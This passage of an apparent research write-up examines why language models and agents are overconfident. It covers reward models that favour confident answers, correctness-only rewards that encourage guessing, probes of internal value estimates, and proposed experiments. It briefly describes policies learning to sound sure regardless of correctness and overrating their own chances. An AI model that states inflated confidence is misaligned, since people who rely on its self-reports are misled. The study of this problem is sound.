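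Nakkiran and colleagues also compared the pretrained Mistral-7B with a version fine-tuned on example answers and with that fine-tuned version after further training by Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). DPO raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones, without a critic. Only the DPO version was badly miscalibrated, so in these models, at least, serious miscalibration appeared without any maximum over learned values.

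The results differ when models state their confidence as a percentage. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured calibration in three ways, before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The table shows the expected calibration error averaged over their six models.

| Measure of confidence | After pretraining | After instruction tuning, in a chat |
|---|---|---|
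| Probability of the answer's letter | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| Probability of "true" when asked whether an answer is correct | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Stated percentage | 0.39 | 0.61 |

The pretrained models were already poor at stating percentages, so much of that error can't come from later reinforcement learning. Some of it may come from how people write. Prasad and Nguyen point out that training text contains more successes than failures, and that people tend to mean about 70% when they say "probably". The pretrained models may also be bad at following the request for a percentage. Instruction tuning adds to the error, but it often combines imitation with some kind of reinforcement learning, so comparing models before and after it doesn't separate their effects.

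Older studies disagree about the second of these. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) reports that instruction tuning damaged calibration, while reinforcement learning from human feedback did little further harm. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) reports that a model trained with such feedback looked badly calibrated, but that a single adjustment that spread its probabilities more evenly largely fixed the problem. That fits a policy that has become uniformly too sharp, as in the example with the favourite answer.

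Human preferences could also reward confidence directly. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Leng and others, which found that reward models used with PPO often give higher scores to confident answers, whether or not they are right. A policy trained on such a reward model learns to sound sure. This is a fixed error in the reward model, similar to the frozen critic's bias towards short answers, and not maximization bias.

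For reasoning models, a reward that counts only correctness is another candidate. As *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes, it gives a model that is unsure an incentive to guess, because a wrong answer costs no more than admitting ignorance. One remedy has the model state a confidence q and subtracts its squared error from the reward. If the true chance of being right is p, the expected reward becomes

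p − [ p(1−q)² + (1−p)q² ] = p² − (q−p)²

This is highest at q = p, so the model does best by stating its real chance of being correct, and it still gains from raising that chance. In practice, the combination can lower accuracy. Ma and colleagues avoided most of this loss by rewarding the reasoning tokens and the stated-confidence tokens separately. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, their method reduced the calibration error of Qwen3-8B from 0.435 to 0.128 and matched the accuracy of ordinary GRPO.

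Ma and colleagues found that ordinary GRPO made this model more overconfident, but the model already had most of its final overconfidence before this training. Alibaba had already trained it to imitate larger Qwen3 models, which had gone through reinforcement learning, so it may have acquired some of their overconfidence.

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives another reason why early behavior persists. Before any training on confidence, reasoning models produce only a narrow range of confidence levels. Reinforcement learning can reinforce only what the model samples, so a model that never outputs "40%" can't be rewarded for it.

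### Value estimates inside the model

Researchers can try to read a model's chance of success from its activations instead of asking the model for it. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, trained a small network, or probe, to predict from a model's activations whether its answer would be correct. The probe predicted about as well with less than 1% of the activations in a layer, even before the model had written any of its answer. They call these activations "value neurons".

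Xu and colleagues then set the top 1% of these coordinates to zero in a 7-billion-parameter model, one layer at a time. Accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 75.2% to 20.3% on average over four layers, while zeroing random coordinates hardly changed it. Zeroing the top 1% in one of those layers barely affected factual recall. The result suggests that the model's reasoning depends on the information in these coordinates, but Xu and colleagues call it preliminary, partly because the coordinates overlap with ones that have unusually large activations and may matter for other reasons.

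However, a probe of this kind can't reveal an inflated estimate, because it is trained to match actual outcomes. If a model's internal estimate were 30 points too high on every task, the probe would learn to subtract 30 points and its predictions would look accurate. Xu and colleagues also measure only whether the probe ranks correct answers above wrong ones, and a constant error would not change that ranking. The probe that Choi and colleagues use as a baseline can't reveal an inflated estimate either. It stayed accurate throughout training, but they kept refitting it to new rewards.

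A more informative experiment would fit the probe before reinforcement learning, freeze it, and compare its predictions with outcomes after training. Activations change during training for many reasons, so the experiment would need a control run without a critic. If the predictions rose relative to the outcomes only when training maximized a critic, that would suggest an inflated internal estimate. Altering the activations directly would also help show whether the stated forecast and the decision to attempt a task change together.

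### Chosen and assigned tasks

It is easier to test whether agents overrate the options they choose, because the test requires no model training. The agent forecasts its success on several tasks. The experimenter then has it attempt either the task with the highest forecast or one drawn at random, and compares forecasts with results for each kind of choice. The options can also be plans for one task or next actions from a saved state, as long as the agent can carry out each one from the same starting point.

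In this invented example, an agent's true chances of success on a pool of tasks average 40%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The table shows how far its average forecast would exceed its success rate under each of four explanations.

| Invented cause | Random task | Best of 4 by forecast | Best of 16 by forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forecast errors (standard deviation 10 points) | 0 | 7.3 | 12.5 |
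| Every forecast 15 points too high | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Both of these | 15 | 22.3 | 27.5 |
| 10 extra points for anything the agent regards as its own choice | 0 | 10 | 10 |

In the first row, the agent's forecasts for the best of four tasks average 54.6%, but it succeeds 47.3% of the time. Selection helps, since the agent would succeed at a random task only 40% of the time, but half of the apparent 14.6-point advantage comes from random error in the forecasts.

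Only random errors make the gap between chosen and assigned tasks grow with the number of options. Ownership bias also creates a gap, but its size doesn't depend on how many alternatives the agent had. Collecting all forecasts before anyone picks a task removes ownership bias.

The experiment has to be fairly large because each attempt either succeeds or fails. It needs roughly 700 attempts per group for an 80% chance of detecting the 7.3-point difference at the 5% significance level. With sixteen options, about 250 per group are enough.

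A second check is to reduce the noise. If the experimenter asks for each forecast ten times and averages the replies, the errors that vary from reply to reply shrink, and the gap for chosen tasks should shrink too. A general tendency to forecast too high would remain.

Kaddour and colleagues combined the forecast from before the attempt with the forecast from the review afterwards, for the same task, so their data already contain a small version of this comparison.

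| Combined forecast minus success rate, in points | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower of the two | 29 | 54 | 26 |
| Average | 37 | 66 | 36 |
| Higher of the two | 44 | 78 | 46 |

The higher of the two forecasts was 7 to 12 points above the average, as expected when taking the maximum of two imperfect estimates. But the averages were already 36 to 66 points too high, and that much larger error doesn't come from taking the maximum.

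The double estimator provides another test, in which one forecaster picks the task and a second, whose errors are independent, supplies the forecast. In the first row of the invented example, the second forecaster would correctly predict 47.3% for the task picked from four. If every forecast is 15 points too high, the second forecaster's prediction would also be 15 points too high. If the two forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.5, half of the 7.3-point gap would remain.

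A new session of the same model is therefore a weak second forecaster, and even a different model may not be independent. Kaddour and colleagues had GPT and Gemini judge each other's patches on 25 tasks. GPT's forecasts averaged 51% and Gemini's averaged 91%, and both were still overconfident.

### Training one model in several ways

All these experiments test for selection at the moment of choice. If maximization during training had raised all the model's forecasts, the effect would also appear on random tasks and would look the same as habits learned from text. Separating these causes requires several training runs from the same starting model, on the same tasks, with an exact checker for the reward.

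In one run, the policy would maximize a learned Q critic trained by bootstrapping. A variant would use the lower of two critics' estimates in the target. Further runs would use PPO with λ set to 1, 0.95 and 0, and a final run would use RLOO. The table gives the change in overconfidence expected under each possible cause.

| Cause | Maximized Q critic | PPO | RLOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximization bias | Rises, but less with the lower of two critics | No rise at λ = 1, possible rise below it | No rise |
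| Reward for correctness alone | Rises | Rises at every λ | Rises |
| Preference for confident answers | Rises only if a preference model supplies the reward | The same | The same |
| Habits from pretraining or instruction tuning | High from the start, little change | The same | The same |

Every run should omit GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which can distort forecasts even when there is no critic. Each method needs several random seeds, since a policy can settle early on a choice that succeeded by chance. The runs should be compared at equal success rates, because a model that solves more tasks will look less overconfident even if its forecasts haven't changed.

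Adding random noise with an average of zero to every reward would make the comparison more informative. In the RLOO run, the noise makes training less steady but doesn't change the expected gradient. In the run with a maximized critic, it adds errors to the critic's estimates that the policy can exploit, so the overestimate should grow, at least until further data corrects it. If overconfidence rises with the noise only in the second run, it would be hard to explain by pretraining text or the wording of the question.

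The experimenter should record both the critic's estimates and the model's stated forecasts, and check them against the results of many continuations from the same point. An inflated critic may not change the stated forecasts, because the policy learns from it which actions to take, not which percentages to report, and developers discard the critic after training. The bias could therefore appear first in the agent's behaviour. If the agent can stop at any step for a small certain reward, a policy trained on inflated values should continue too often, because maximizing over later actions raises the estimated value of continuing but not of stopping. The agent might still give accurate odds when asked.
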